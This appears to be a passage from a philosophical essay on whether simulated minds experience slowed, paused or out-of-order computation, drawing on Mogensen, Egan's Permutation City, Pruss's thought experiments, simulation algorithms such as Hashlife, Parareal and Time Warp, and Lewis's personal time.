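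They place physical time at the level of the algorithm and give it degree 1, so someone who accepts the objection can still think that a computer running at the right speed would be conscious. They think a timing requirement conflicts with the wording of some definitions of computational functionalism, because the task would no longer be independent of the hardware, but that the solution is to enrich the notion of computation rather than reject functionalism. A computationalist who adopts the richer notion can keep the experience premise, but can no longer assume that a run with a thousand-year stop is the same computation as an uninterrupted run.

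The richer notion might include the timing of the brain's rhythms. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, writes that in the nervous system "timing is a big deal". Drawing on the work of the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, he bets that the firing of individual neurons and the large-scale electrical oscillations seen in an EEG affect each other. The oscillations make a neuron more or less likely to fire at a given instant, and when it fires determines which group of neurons it acts with. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that the details may be wrong.

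Even if they are right, they mostly concern relative timing. When a whole simulation slows down, each neuron still fires with the same group, and a rhythm of ten cycles a second still completes ten cycles in each simulated second. An experiment that Mogensen reports has the same limitation. Mioni and colleagues (2020) used electrical stimulation to speed up or slow down people's alpha rhythm, which runs at about 8 to 12 cycles a second, and could increase or decrease how long people judged a stimulus to last. They changed one rhythm while the stimulus kept its usual pace, a mismatch that doesn't arise when the whole simulation slows down.

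Godfrey-Smith makes two other claims that apply more widely. He thinks an experience that lasts a millisecond longer is a different experience, even if nobody could tell, and a slowed experience presumably lasts much longer. He also thinks that writing values into memory addresses very quickly only represents the brain's oscillations and doesn't reproduce them. If he is right about the second claim, the experience premise fails for ordinary digital simulations at any speed, regardless of the timing premise.

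### Felt duration and clock duration

If a slow run does contain the experience, how much pleasure or pain it contains is still unsettled. *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, lists as an open question whether a pleasant or unpleasant experience should count by its objective duration or by how long it feels. The answer could matter a great deal for digital minds, because fast hardware might fit what feels like a lifetime into hours.

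Mogensen distinguishes felt duration from judged duration. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes, both at the time and ever afterwards, that it lasted five is no better off for the mistake. So if subjective duration matters, it has to be part of how the pain feels. On one theory he considers, felt duration depends on how fast a person's thoughts run compared with events around them. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that a few seconds had seemed like five minutes, which would make sense if the student's thoughts were racing. On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, and felt duration is measured by the number of frames.

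On both theories, a simulated hour feels the same length however fast the simulation runs, because the thoughts slow down along with the rest of the simulation and the number of frames stays the same. But Mogensen doubts that either quantity matters in itself. Racing thoughts may make a pain more intense, but if they don't, it is hard to see why they would make it worse. He thinks people care about felt duration partly because they understand it only vaguely.

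Many people resist this conclusion when they think about the simulations of Simone's life, which run the same computations at different speeds. They find it natural that each run contains the same amount of good and bad feeling. Mogensen considers two arguments for their view but accepts neither.

One argument is that Simone and her copies could not tell their experiences apart. But to compare a fast life with a slow one, we have to decide which instants to pair. Pairing them by the clock makes the lives easy to tell apart, while pairing them by felt time assumes from the start that felt time matters. If any pairing is allowed, two minds with almost no memory provide a counterexample. One feels a constant pain for one second, and the other feels the same pain for two. Pairing each instant t of the shorter pain with instant 2t of the longer one always matches indistinguishable instants, yet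 the longer pain is surely worse.

Mogensen's example shows that indistinguishable pains can differ in badness, but not that a slow computation contains more pain. If each step simulates one millisecond, a one-second pain takes a thousand steps and a two-second pain takes two thousand. A computationalist can agree that the two-second pain is worse, because it takes more steps. The example doesn't cover the case where the same thousand steps run at half speed.

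The other argument, which Mogensen discusses in section 4.3 of his paper, is that every run of Simone's life contains the same felt good and bad because the Turing machine model doesn't include elapsed time. Mogensen replies that the model is presumably incomplete. Critics of the computational theory have long treated the absence of time from its models as a fault. Weiskopf (2004), in *The place of time in cognition*, describes the complaint of researchers who prefer to model the mind as a dynamical system, in which quantities change continuously. They object that cognition always unfolds in real time, and that models built from discrete steps need extra assumptions about timing to capture this. Defenders of the computational theory have often supplied these assumptions in reply, for instance about how long a brain takes to perform a given operation. That is reasonable, but in doing so they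 concede that the bare model leaves something out, and they can't then conclude that whatever it leaves out makes no difference.

This is an objection to an argument whose conclusion may still be true. The metro map doesn't show that the distances differ either. Mogensen says he has no proof that felt duration is unimportant, and he presents his paper as a challenge to those who think it matters. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, he puts the probability that animals differ in their rate of experience in a morally relevant way at roughly 10 to 30 per cent. Jason Schukraft, whose work inspired the paper, had put it at 70 per cent.

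### A faster brain and an idle processor

One can argue that speed is irrelevant without appealing to Turing machines or any other computer. Suppose two identical brains go through the same physical events, but everything in one happens twice as fast, so the gaps between neural firings are half as long. Many people would say that the two brains have equally good or bad experiences.

Mogensen's objection still applies if the reason for this judgement is that both brains go through the same states in the same order. A list of brain states without times is as incomplete as a list of configurations without times. A defender of the judgement can ask what the list fails to explain about consciousness. If the only answer is that experience takes time, the defender can agree and still deny that the amount of time affects the experience's value. The two sides then seem to have different starting points,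 and I don't see an argument that would move either of them. I think computationalism can accommodate the intuition that the two brains are equal, but doesn't prove it.

Running a simulation slowly differs from time dilation in relativity, though the two look similar. An hour of pain on a fast spaceship can take much longer than an hour by clocks on Earth. Mogensen measures a pain by its proper time, the time on an ideal clock travelling with the sufferer, so he would count one hour. For a simulated person, though, that clock would sit next to the computer and show external time. The simulated clock in her kitchen would show an hour however slowly the computer ran.

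The commenter who distinguished delay from slower signals makes a different reply, which doesn't require felt duration to matter. If a lower clock speed only lengthens the waits between signals, the extra time is like time spent unconscious, which makes a pain no worse. Two of Simone's runs at different clock speeds on the same processor would then contain the same amount of pain, even as measured by an outside clock. Mogensen assumes that Simone's good and bad experiences take up very different amounts of objective time in different runs, but he grants in an endnote that someone might reject this assumption if conscious experience comes in bursts with gaps between them.

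His own discussion of such bursts shows how one would calculate the total pain. If each burst lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, then filling the gaps with pain multiplies the total by 1 + y/x. With bursts of 30 milliseconds and gaps of 10, the total rises by a third. Lengthening the gaps without filling them adds no pain, because nobody feels anything during them.

### An hour of pain over 9,900 years

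Suppose a computer simulates an hour of steady pain as 3.6 million moments of one millisecond each. It computes one moment a day, which takes a millisecond, and is idle the rest of the time. The run takes 3.6 million days, or about 9,900 years, but the computer is active for only one hour of it, and the pain feels an hour long to the person. This assumes that millisecond moments can add up to an experience, even though the specious present, the stretch of time that people seem to experience all at once, is far longer.

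| Run | Start to finish | Active computing | Felt duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | one hour | one hour | one hour |
| Delayed: a millisecond's work each day | about 9,900 years | one hour | one hour |
| Slowed: a full day's work on each moment | about 9,900 years | about 9,900 years | one hour |
| Stopped once, for 1,000 years | 1,000 years and one hour | one hour | one hour |
| Fast: a microsecond's work on each moment, no delay | 3.6 seconds | 3.6 seconds | one hour |

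Measured by felt duration, every run contains an hour of pain, as the last column shows. The column for active computing gives the amount by clock time, if there is pain only while the computer is working. The two measures agree for the delayed and stopped runs. They differ for the slowed run, which contains 9,900 years of pain by clock time, and for the fast run, which contains only 3.6 seconds.

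The column for the whole span matters only if the pain continues while the computer is idle, which would be so if holding a state in memory were enough for the experience. The delayed run would then contain 9,900 years of pain even by the clock, because filling the gaps would multiply the hour by 86.4 million. Without this extra assumption, a hedonist has no reason to consider the delay harmful. Under other theories of welfare, the delay could be harmful for different reasons, for instance because the person wanted to see something in the outside world that will be long gone.

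So a hedonist who thinks that idle computers feel nothing can accept delays and stops without choosing between felt time and clock time. If the simulation is slowed, they have to choose, and the slowing also makes clock time harder to apply than it looks. A single processor simulating a brain updates the neurons one after another, so even in a millisecond of active computing, it spends only part of the time on the neurons involved in the pain. Anyone who measures the pain by clock time has to decide whether the rest of that millisecond counts.

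## How moments can be computed out of order

A computer that simulates a day in order computes each state from the one before. To produce a later moment such as M4 first, it has to get that state another way. The best-known attempt is in Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), in which Paul Durham has himself scanned and runs the result as a program, called a Copy. The Copy wakes in a simulated flat with Durham's memories and runs seventeen times slower than a brain, so ten seconds for him take nearly three minutes of external time.

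### Durham's ten-second jump

According to SuperSummary's *Plot Summary*, Durham runs trials in which he makes the Copy's time steps coarser, then scrambles the order of its brain states, and finally spreads the model across thousands of processor clusters and across time. The Copy feels no difference. In one trial, Durham jumps the Copy's mental state ten seconds ahead and then computes the states in between in reverse order, so the processors start with a state in which the Copy already remembers all ten seconds.

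*Dust*, an online critique of the novel, quotes the Copy's thoughts about another trial, in which the program "spelt out his life DBCEA" but it still felt like ABCDE. He decides that experience depends only on the pattern, not on cause and effect. This leads him to the "dust theory", in which scattered states need no machine.

According to the critique, nobody could calculate a final state "complete with memories" without calculating the states that produce those memories. This objection relies on computational irreducibility, the idea that for some processes there is no quicker way to find a later state than to work through the steps. The critique treats the objection as minor because the dust theory doesn't depend on how Durham came to invent it. The objection is more serious for the same-computation premise, because a computer that reaches the later state through different steps may be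 carrying out a different computation.

In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions that he first posted in 2007, Egan concedes that the jump would "almost certainly" be impossible without computing thousands of intermediate states. He included it because it seemed the simplest way to dramatise the idea that a Copy's experience should not depend on how his states are arranged in time or space.

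Egan also describes a version that would work. The programmer calls the ordinary format for recording the Copy's states "canonical". The computer then computes all ten seconds in order in another format and translates only the last state into the canonical one. The other format could differ only in how it encodes numbers, or it could hide how the data reflect the layout of the simulated body.

This makes the jump possible, but the computer has already computed the ten seconds in order. If the format makes no difference to the Copy, as most computationalists would expect, he may have lived through those seconds before the backward run began. Otherwise, computationalists need to explain which formats support experience and why. Egan notes that anyone who finds it obvious that the format is irrelevant doesn't need the experiments.

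Egan also admits that the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's state at the end depends only on his state at the start, however the computer gets from one to the other. Even if computing the states backwards had left the Copy with no experience for ten seconds, he would have come out with the same memories and reported that everything felt normal. The Copy realizes this in the novel, and Egan grants that he and Durham are arguably irrational to go ahead anyway, in case something surprises them.

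In earlier experiments, Durham re-ran previous Copies hundreds of times, changing their surroundings to see whether anything would stop them from shutting themselves down. He could have learned something from these experiments because the changes altered the Copies' states and so could have altered what they did, whereas changing only the order of computation can't alter what Copies do.

### Which states depend on which

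Two small rules show when a computer can jump ahead and when it can go back. Both work on the whole numbers 0 to 6. The first multiplies the current number by 3 and the second squares it, and each then keeps only the remainder after division by 7, written "mod 7".

| Current state x | Next state under 3x mod 7 | Next state under x² mod 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
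| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |

Starting from 1, the multiplying rule gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. The fifth state is four multiplications away from the start, so a computer can find it directly from 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. A much longer jump is just as easy. The states repeat every six steps, and a million divided by 6 leaves a remainder of 4, so the state after a million steps is also 4.

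The computer can also run this rule backwards. Multiplying by 5 undoes multiplying by 3, because 3 × 5 is 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Starting from the fifth state, 4, the computer gets 6, then 2, then 3, then 1. Durham's experiment would work here as the novel describes it, without the computer first running the states in order. But the causes would be different, because the fifth state comes directly from the first, and the fourth comes from the fifth.

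With squaring, by contrast, the current state doesn't determine the previous one. Both 2 and 5 lead to 4, so either could have come before it. Going back to 5 is a dead end, because no number in the table leads to 5. Going back to 2 leaves a choice between 3 and 4 for the state before that, and 3 is another dead end. Squaring does allow jumps forward, since n steps from x always lead to x raised to the power 2ⁿ. Jumping ahead and going back are separate abilities, and Durham's experiment needs both.

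A rule is reversible if every state has exactly one predecessor. A state with no predecessor, like 3, 5 or 6 under squaring, is called a Garden-of-Eden state. A simulation can be in such a state only if it starts there. If the number of states is finite and two of them lead to the same next state, at least one state must have no predecessor. Under squaring, each of the seven states leads to one next state, but two states lead to 1, two to 2 and two to 4, so three states have no predecessor.

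Durham later plans to start a simulated universe in a Garden-of-Eden state, so that somebody inside who traced its history back to that state would know that no other history was possible. The universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change by the same local rule. The mathematician Yair Glasner pointed out to Egan that a theorem by Edward Moore and John Myhill undermines the plan. If such an automaton has Garden-of-Eden states, it must also have different states with the same successor, so its inhabitants can't in general tell which state came before. Under the squaring rule, too, a history that starts at 3 goes next to 2, but somebody who finds the world in state 2 can't tell whether it was previously in 3 or 4.

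Egan says the theorem holds in both directions, which is slightly too strong for an infinite grid. Under an automaton called Rule 90, every state has four possible predecessors, so the past can be ambiguous even when there is no Garden of Eden (a state with no predecessor).

Durham's own program would be hard to run backwards because it discards information. It computes the Copy's body in great detail but saves effort elsewhere. It stops keeping track of his bodily waste before the waste reaches the bladder or bowel, and it reduces a painting behind his back to a single grey rectangle. Many different earlier states could therefore lead to the same later one. A programmer could make the program reversible by adding a record of everything it discards, but the computer would have to run forwards first to record what was actually discarded.

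Finding a possible past is easier than finding the right one. C2 Wiki's *Non Chronological Simulation* gives the example of playing chess backwards. Most pieces move as usual, pawns retreat, and a captured piece can return to a square that an enemy piece has just left. This works if any legal past will do, but getting every piece back to its starting square is much harder. Similarly, if a programmer invents an M5 in which a simulated person remembers breakfast, a reversible rule will supply an M4, M3, M2 and M1, but nothing guarantees that the person eats breakfast in any of them.

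### Looking ahead with Hashlife

Some programs skip steps, even for rules that have no simple formula. Hashlife, which Bill Gosper devised in the early 1980s, does this for Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell is either live or dead. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, so influence can spread at most one cell per step.

Cells outside an 8-by-8 square can't affect its middle 4-by-4 block within two steps, so the program can compute that block two steps ahead from the square alone. It stores the result and looks it up if the same 8-by-8 pattern appears again, anywhere on the grid and at any later step. It combines these results into results for larger squares. A 16-by-16 square gives its middle 8-by-8 block four steps ahead, and each further doubling of the side doubles the number of steps.

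Hashlife therefore starts with the near future of small squares and builds the later state of a large square from those stored results, without assembling the whole grid at every step in between. It can skip vast numbers of steps when a pattern is repetitive, but it may be slower than an ordinary program when a pattern is chaotic, because few squares recur.

After Egan called the ten-second jump almost certainly impossible, a reader, Jack Boyce, told him about Hashlife. Egan doubts that anything similar could work efficiently for a human body. The Game of Life can imitate any computation, but Hashlife speeds up some patterns more than others, and he thinks it is unlikely to speed up patterns that carry out complex computations.

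If someone built a simulated person out of Life cells, Hashlife could look up the ticking of her kitchen clock after working it out once. It could look up a stretch of her thinking only if exactly the same pattern of cells had occurred before. M4 differs from the moments before it partly because it includes new memories, and the computer would have to work out the patterns that carry those memories at least once.

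### Starting from a guess with Parareal

A computer can also start simulating the afternoon before it has finished the morning, by estimating how the morning will end. Parareal, which Jacques-Louis Lions, Yvon Maday and Gabriel Turinici introduced in 2001, does this to divide a long simulation among many processors. It first runs a fast, rough method through the whole simulated period to estimate the state at the start of each slice of time. Then each processor takes one slice and runs a slower, more accurate method from that estimate, all at the same time. The program then corrects its estimates and repeats the process.

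To correct its estimate of the state at the end of a slice, the algorithm runs the crude method from the latest estimate of the slice's start. It then adds the amount by which the crude method fell short of the accurate one in the previous round. Suppose the state is a number that starts at 1, and that the accurate method triples it in each slice while the crude method doubles it.

| Stage | End of slice 1 | End of slice 2 | End of slice 3 |
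|---|---|---|---|
| Crude first pass | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| After one correction | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| After two corrections | 3 | 9 | 26 |
| After three corrections | 3 | 9 | 27 |

In the first correction, for example, slice 2 starts from 3, and the crude method doubles this to 6. In the previous round, slice 2 started from 2, and the accurate method gave 6 while the crude one gave 4. Adding this difference of 2 to the new crude result gives 8.

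Each round makes at least one more slice exactly right, starting with the earliest. In the worst case, the slices become correct one at a time, in their original order, and the program needs as many rounds as there are slices. Parareal saves time only if the estimates become good enough in far fewer rounds. It tends to work poorly for wave-like processes and low-viscosity fluids, and nobody knows how well it would work for a brain.

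With Parareal, the processors could compute M4 at the same time as M1, but they would start from a rough estimate of how M3 ends. The person's first memory of breakfast would therefore come from that estimate and not from a breakfast simulated in detail. Later rounds would replace this M4 with better versions. If each version involves experience, the computer produces several slightly different afternoons before the final one. For simulations that have to reach a particular ending, the C2 Wiki page similarly suggests telling the rough story first and fitting in the details afterwards, as storytellers do.

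### Running ahead with Time Warp

Engineers sometimes reorder the parts of a simulation on purpose. Jefferson describes a method called Time Warp in *Virtual Time* (1985). Its basic mechanics already appear in Jefferson and Sovizral's *Fast Concurrent Simulation Using the Time Warp Mechanism, Part I* (1982). The simulation consists of many processes that affect one another only by sending messages. Each process has its own clock, which shows virtual time. In a simulated life, virtual time would be internal time.

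Jefferson defines event A as causing event B if a chain of events leads from A to B, where each event either comes before the next one in the same process or sends it a message. If A causes B, the computer must finish A before it starts B. If no such chain exists, it may run them at the same time, or run B first even if A has the earlier virtual time.

This allows the computer to reorder many moments from different people's lives. If two strangers live in separate simulated towns and nothing passes between them, the computer can simulate one stranger's Tuesday before the other's Monday. It doesn't allow the computer to reorder M1 to M5, because each of these moments leads to the next.

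In practice, a process in Time Warp has no way to determine whether a message with an earlier time is still on its way, so it runs ahead with the messages it has, without waiting. In Jefferson's example, a process has reached virtual time 162 when a message arrives that it should have received at 135. It goes back to the last state it saved before 135 and runs forward again with the new message. It also sends an "antimessage" to cancel each message it sent between 135 and 162. If a receiver has already acted on a cancelled message, it rolls back too.

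The system can also compute which events are final. It finds the earliest virtual time on any process's clock and the earliest virtual sending time of any message that its receiver has not yet processed. No process can roll back past the earlier of these two times, so all events before it are final.

Suppose one process simulates the person and another simulates her neighbour. Her process might reach noon while his is still at nine o'clock, when he rings her doorbell. The system would then discard the rest of her morning and compute it again with the doorbell in it. It had computed her noon before his nine o'clock, but only on the assumption that nobody would call. In the final version, every event comes after its causes. Jefferson calls the rollback "completely transparent" to the process, so the person in the final version would remember nothing of the discarded morning, though this leaves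 open whether anyone lived through it.

### Starting from saved states

Saving states allows much freer reordering than Time Warp does. Suppose the computer needs to produce ten seconds of a Copy's life backwards, in 10,000 steps of one millisecond. It can't reverse the rule, but it has the starting state, so one way is to begin again from there for every state. It takes 10,000 steps to get the last state, 9,999 to get the one before it, and so on, for a total of about 50 million. By the end, the computer has simulated the first millisecond 10,000 times and the last one once.

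Running forward once and saving every state takes far less computation. For the backward run, the computer loads the state before the last one and applies the rule to get the last state. Then it loads the state before that and applies the rule again. This takes only 20,000 steps in total. The computer works out each state afresh by the rule, so the backward run isn't a replay, but the input for each step comes from storage, not from the step just computed.

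The second computer could produce the shuffled day in this way, and it needs fewer saved states than one might expect.

| Years since the second run began | Moment | State it starts from | Where the second computer gets that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | M4 | end of M3 | saved from an earlier run |
| 100 | M2 | end of M1 | saved from an earlier run |
| 200 | M5 | end of M4 | its own work in year 0 |
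| 300 | M1 | start of the day | the original description of the person |
| 400 | M3 | end of M2 | its own work in year 100 |

Only M4 and M2 need saved states, because only they are computed before the moment that should lead to them. The shuffle leaves two of the four links intact. M4 still leads to M5, two centuries later, and M2 still leads to M3. If the second computer ran the day fully backwards, from M5 to M1, it would break all four links and need four saved states.

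The earlier run could have stopped at the end of M3, in which case the second run would be the first to compute M4 and M5. Even then, the two runs together are an ordinary run of the whole day, in order, with long gaps in it. The earlier run computes M1, M2 and M3, and the second computer continues with M4 and, two centuries later, M5. The M2, M1 and M3 that the second computer produces are repeats.

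The same is true of any shuffle that uses only saved states and the ordinary rule. To compute M5 by the rule, a computer needs the end of M4, which it can get only by applying the rule to the end of M3, and so on back to M1. However it schedules the work, M1 through M4 must have been computed in order before M5, even if different machines computed different parts.

A computer can avoid that chain only by getting some state in another way. It might calculate the state directly with a formula, as with 3⁴, or look up the parts that have occurred before, as Hashlife does. It might guess the state and correct the guess later, as in Parareal and Time Warp. Or it might hit on the right state by luck, a possibility the Copy considers when he reflects that his experience might have arisen by chance. Luck is hopeless as a method because a state of just 300 binary digits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible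 values, and a record of a person would need far more digits.

Each of these alternatives changes what causes what. As with the djinn's shortcut, a computationalist who thinks the steps matter can deny that it is still the same computation, even though every state is correct.

A defender of the same-computation premise for the shuffled day might therefore point to the ordered chain and say that the computers did carry out the original computation, just not in the order listed in the second computer's log. That defence works, but it makes the example less radical. Durham's story suggests that a computer could produce a life out of order *instead of* in order. With saved states, it produces the life in order and then repeats some of its moments. Whether those repeats add any experience is a separate question.

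## Which order the simulated person lives through

The second computer produces M4 three centuries before M1, but in M4 the person remembers M1. If she lives through the moments in one order and not another, something has to make that so. There are three candidates:

1. *External time.* She lives through the moments in the order in which the computer produces them.
2. *Causal order.* One moment comes before another if it helps to bring the other about.
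3. *Memory.* One moment comes before another if she remembers it in the other.

In ordinary life, time, causation and memory all give the same order. Breakfast happens before lunch, it leaves traces in the brain that last until lunch, and at lunch people remember it. To find out which of the three determines the order a person lives through, we need cases where they give different orders.

### Hoyle's pigeonholes

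An early version of the memory view appears in *October the First is Too Late*, a science fiction novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle (1966). In it, a physicist called John Sinclair explains time to a composer using a long row of numbered pigeonholes. In the preface, Hoyle tells readers to take the novel's discussions of time and consciousness seriously.

Each pigeonhole contains a story and some statements about the stories in the other pigeonholes. In number 137, the statements about lower numbers are mostly right, while those about higher numbers are vague or wrong. If someone picks number 137, that pigeonhole is the present, the lower numbers are its past and the higher ones its future. Whenever a clerk looks into a pigeonhole, a person has that pigeonhole's conscious moment. The clerk can look into number 1, then 100, then 2, then 99, or go back to the same one a million times. Sinclair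 says the person will always have the same impression of time flowing steadily, because she can know only what the pigeonholes contain.

This anticipates Durham's experiments in *Permutation City* by 28 years, but Sinclair is not a computationalist. The clerk only looks at contents that already exist, and nothing in the pigeonholes computes anything. Sinclair later replaces the clerk with a spot of light that brings consciousness wherever it falls, and he says this light is outside present-day physics.

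The composer objects that a series of choices seems to bring back the flow of time. Sinclair answers that a sequence is a logical idea and doesn't involve time. The numbers on the pigeonholes are a sequence of that kind, but the light falls on one pigeonhole and then on another, so its sequence does involve time. If conscious moments occur in the order 1, 100, 2, 99, Sinclair still has to explain why the person doesn't live through them in that order. He shows only that she couldn't tell if she did. Zuboff's scientists made the same mistake when they argued from what a neuron could not register.

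Sinclair's version improves on a simple appeal to memory because the statements in each pigeonhole have to match what is in the others. A memory of a breakfast that never happened would match nothing. In the shuffled day, the person's memories in M4 do match M1, M2 and M3.

### Alice and her backups

*Another really weird thought experiment* (Pruss 2020) describes a case in which the candidates differ. Alice is a person who can move from one machine to another. Each of her states determines the next, she has no outside input, and a hard drive constantly backs her up. On a machine called AliceOne, she has experiences E0, E1, E2 and E3 at times 0, 1, 2 and 3. Someone then destroys AliceOne and loads the backup from just before time 2 into AliceTwo, where Alice has E2 again at time 4. Someone then destroys AliceTwo and loads the backup from just before time 1 into AliceThree, where she has E1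 again at time 5. Finally, a natural disaster destroys all the hardware and backups.

| What fixes the order | Order of Alice's last two experiences |
|---|---|
| External time | E2, then E1 |
| Causal order | neither comes first |
| Memory | E1 belongs before E2 |

The causal order depends on where the backups came from. The second E2 comes from the first E1, and the second E1 comes from the first E0, so neither of the last two experiences affects the other. During the second E2, Alice remembers an E1, but during the second E1 she doesn't remember any E2. She can't tell from memory which of the two E1s she remembers, because they are exactly alike.

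Pruss thinks the obvious answer is the order in external time: E0, E1, E2, E3, E2, E1. Suppose E1 is unpleasant, and someone tells Alice during the second E2 what will happen next. It would be rational for her to dread E1 because it is in her future, and it is in her future only if the order is that of external time.

In the online discussion of *timeless flow of consciousness*, Pruss gives a week-long example. Alice thinks about calculus on days 1 to 4, and then an operator backs up her memory. She thinks about the foundations of mathematics on day 5 and about group theory on day 6. The operator then restores the backup, so on day 7 she thinks about the foundations of mathematics again. If she hated day 5, then at the end of day 6 it seems rational for her to dread day 7. Nothing she computes on day 6 affects what she computes on day 7, so Pruss concludes that causal connections between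 computations don't fix the order she lives through.

This argument assumes that Alice survives the restoration, which is a separate question. Suppose the operator loads the same backup into a second machine on day 5 and runs it beside the first. Both streams think about the foundations of mathematics at the same time, and it is natural to say that Alice's life has branched. Delaying the second machine by two days changes nothing inside either stream. Yet on Pruss's reading, the delay has the odd effect of joining the two branches into a single sequence, with foundations first, then group theory, then foundations again. Someone who favours causal order can say that there are two branches with or without the delay, and that Alice's dread on day 6 is like dreading something that will happen to a twin.

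Pruss is not fully confident that external time determines the order either. He imagines AliceTwo and AliceThree in a room that travels from time 5 back to time 4. Inside the room, E2 still happens before E1, but in external time E1 now happens first. Pruss finds it unclear which event Alice experiences first, and the more such cases he considers, the more indeterminate the order seems to him.

He concludes that at least one of five claims is true:

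- Time travel is impossible.
- People cannot move from one piece of hardware to another.
- Nobody survives restoration from a backup.
- The order of experiences has no tight connection to which attitudes are rational.
- The order of experiences can be quite indeterminate.

The second claim is hard to combine with the view that the hardware makes no difference. A commenter adds a sixth possibility, that the order of experiences is not tightly connected to externally measured time. A computationalist who relies on causal order can accept both this possibility and the fifth claim, because causal order puts some of Alice's experiences before others but leaves the last two unordered.

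The same approach gives a definite account of the shuffled day. The earlier run and the second computer's M4 and M5 form one causal chain, in the usual order. The second computer's M2 and M3 branch off from the first M1. Its own M1 starts afresh, and no other moment is computed from it. This M1 does not come causally after M5, although the computer produced it a century later.

### A life in one turn of a crank

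Causal order can also exist without succession in time. Pruss imagines a system of gears that computes everything a deterministic brain computes in a lifetime. An ordinary computer reuses its circuits, but this machine has separate gears for each intermediate result. A day simulated in steps of one millisecond would need 86.4 million sets of gears, each taking its input from the one before.

In Pruss's imaginary world, the gears are perfectly rigid and mesh perfectly, so a push travels through them instantly, whereas in a real machine it would take time. When someone turns the crank, the gears for the last evening of the life reach their final positions at the same instant as the gears for the first morning. The evening gears are in those positions because the morning gears are in theirs, so the states have an explanatory order but no order in time. Pruss concludes that either computational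 theories of mind are false, or a person can have many years of experience without any real time passing between its parts.

One commenter doubts that such a machine could compute anything. A physical switch has to give off some energy to settle into its new state, or it would keep bouncing, so a frictionless computer seems impossible. Pruss replies that the gears can have some friction, as long as one turn of the crank still moves them all at once. The crank drives every gear, so none of them bounce, though turning it might take superhuman strength.

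In *Computationalism and subjective time*, Pruss (2024) replaces the gears with Conway's Game of Life, calling its cells full or empty instead of live or dead. A full cell with two or three full neighbours stays full, and an empty cell with exactly three becomes full. Every other cell is empty at the next step. Since the game can run any computation, a large enough pattern could be conscious if computationalism is true.

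In Pruss's imaginary world, space is a three-dimensional grid, and special particles mark each point as full or empty. Each flat layer of particles instantaneously causes the next layer along the z-axis, following the rules of the game, and all the particles disappear by the next moment. For example, a row of three full cells produces a column of three in the next layer and a row again in the one after. On a screen these rows and columns appear one after another, but in Pruss's world they are stacked and all exist at a single instant.

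A stack containing a simulated person would hold her breakfast in one layer and her lunch in a higher one. Both layers would exist at the same time, so external time wouldn't order the two meals. Causal order and memory both put breakfast first. Ordering the layers from top to bottom wouldn't work as well, because each layer determines the one above it but usually not the one below.

### A green sensation after a red one

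In the discussion of the gears, a commenter called Brian uses Pruss's case to argue against computationalism. Suppose your day begins with a sensation of red and ends with a sensation of green. Brian finds it very plausible that any stream of experience exactly like yours must include a green sensation that occurs objectively after a red one. He calls this thesis "temporal congruence". But if computationalism is true, the gears could carry out the same computations as your brain, with those for green happening no later than those for red. The gears would then produce a stream exactly like yours that violates temporal congruence. Brian concludes that computationalism is false.

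Pruss points out that some mismatches between experience and time are harmless. A spectator sees a football leave the player's foot before hearing the kick, although both happen at the same time. Someone can also experience A and then B, but later have the impression that B came first. That impression is a third experience, and it can be wrong. Temporal congruence rules out a stranger case, in which a person experiences A before B even though B occurs earlier than A or at the same time. Pruss says this at least sounds like a contradiction.

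But suppose a time traveller sees something red at breakfast, then steps into a time machine and sees something green a thousand years earlier. Her experience could feel just like that of someone who sees red and then green on an ordinary day. If time travel is possible, Brian's thesis is false unless "objectively after" can mean later in the traveller's own time. Pruss favours that reading because he regards this internal time as objective. A computationalist can then make the same claim about the gears. If internal time is the causal order of the states, green comes objectively after red in the machine too, and temporal congruence is no longer an objection. Pruss considers this reply a serious possibility, but he would apply it only to a system that forms a single unified thing, and he doubts that a collection of gears does.

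He suggests that the objection might still work against A-theorists, who believe in an objective present. If there is only one real timeline and time travel is impossible, nobody can appeal to a separate internal time, and an A-theorist would have to reject computationalism. But A-theorists may not have to give up time travel. *Paradoxes of Time Travel to the Future* (2022) argues that much of Lewis's theory can survive without eternalism, the view that past, present and future are equally real.

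Pruss also doubts the choice of red and green, because he suspects that nobody could perceive colours in a world with very different physical laws. He recommends a more abstract example, such as thinking about integrals. The same worry about order arises with this example, since someone can finish one calculation and then start another.

Brian's other example, a musical scale, is a problem for the memory view. Suppose a singer goes slowly down the scale, and on the last note the listener gets a false memory of hearing it rise. Brian denies that this is the same experience as hearing the scale rise, and he seems right, because the listener heard the high notes first and then misremembered the order. If memory alone fixed the order in which the listener lived through the notes, the memory of a rising scale would be true.

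A computationalist could rule out the gears and the stacked layers by requiring a conscious computation to unfold in external time. Pruss thinks this requirement would be ad hoc, and that computationalists do better to accept that subjective time need not have anything to do with external time. It would be ad hoc if its only purpose were to exclude these cases, but anyone who already believes that causation needs time has an independent reason for it.

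### Lewis's personal time

Lewis's idea of personal time combines memory with causal order. A time traveller's wristwatch is only a rough guide to it, because a watch can run fast or slow. To define it exactly, Lewis numbers all the stages of the traveller's life so that they follow the usual regularities: infancy comes first and old age last, memories accumulate, food digests and hair grows. He claims that only one numbering does this, apart from the choice of where to start counting. He compares personal time to distance along a winding mountain railway. A place two miles to the east might be nine miles down the line, but distance along the line isn't another dimension of space.

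The regularities are not enough by themselves. Lewis imagines a demon who creates a man called Fred with randomly chosen features. Much later, someone called Sam gradually comes to resemble Fred as he was at his creation. When the resemblance is perfect, the demon destroys Sam. Sam's life followed by Fred's looks like the life of a single time traveller who vanishes and reappears in the past. Lewis says they are two people, because Fred's first stages don't depend on Sam's last ones. In a real life, the properties of each stage depend on the stages just before it in personal time.

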